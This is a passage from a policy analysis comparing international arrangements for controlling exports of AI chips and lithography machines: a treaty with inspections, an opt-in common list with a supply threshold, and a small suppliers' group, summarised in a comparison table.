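Negotiators of a treaty would first have to agree on what to forbid. They might forbid any cluster above a certain size that inspectors have not visited. If China stayed out, it could sell its own chips without inspection to anyone who found the treaty's terms too strict. If it joined, American or neutral inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres, and Chinese or neutral inspectors would need access to American ones. Neither government has offered that. The United States Senate would also have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from signature to entry into force.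 Several generations of AI chips would be released during a similar delay, so the negotiators would have to leave the technical limits to a committee with power to change them.

#### A common list in another forum

The most modest proposal is to keep a list like Wassenaar's but have another group maintain it. The G7, in which the EU already takes part, could do this but would need to invite South Korea and Taiwan. A Pax Silica working group could also do it if the Netherlands and Taiwan took part. Or the 41 Wassenaar members other than Russia could meet separately and publish the entries they agree on. Any of these groups could use the 500 series as a first draft.

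Instead of requiring consensus, the new forum could let each government opt in to an entry, so that no one could block the others. But a government could then opt out and its companies could take the sales. To guard against this, an entry could take effect only once the countries that supply, say, 90% of the item have accepted it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar condition, requiring ratification by industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions. For the most advanced lithography machines, the Netherlands alone would meet the 90% condition. For AI chips, the count would depend on whether the drafters credited a chip to its American designer or its Taiwanese manufacturer, and China's growing output could eventually make 90% impossible to reach without its agreement.

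| Proposal | Membership | Decision rule | Enforcement | Civilian trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CoCom for chips | Five or six main suppliers | Consensus, perhaps with a veto on large sales | National, with shared intelligence | Tolerable for machines, too slow for ordinary chip orders |
| Non-proliferation treaty | As many states as possible, including China if it agrees | Ratification, with a committee to update the limits | International inspection | Could guarantee access for peaceful uses |
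| Common list elsewhere | Willing Wassenaar members and some outsiders | Opt-in, with a minimum share of supply | National | Much as under the present lists |

The common list is the easiest to start, since the EU and the United Kingdom already have most of their lists in common and the United States controls many of the same items. It would do little about smuggling or rented computing unless the members also agreed to share information about refused export licences and customers. A small suppliers' group would deal with those problems better. The two could work together, with a few governments handling sensitive cases and a larger group of governments copying the list.

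Neither a suppliers' group without China nor an opt-in list would do much to control models. The group would leave out most of the companies that publish strong open-weight models, and the list could never reach 90% of the supply of something anyone can copy. Of the three options, only a treaty could in principle bind Chinese developers, and only if China also wanted to restrict publication.
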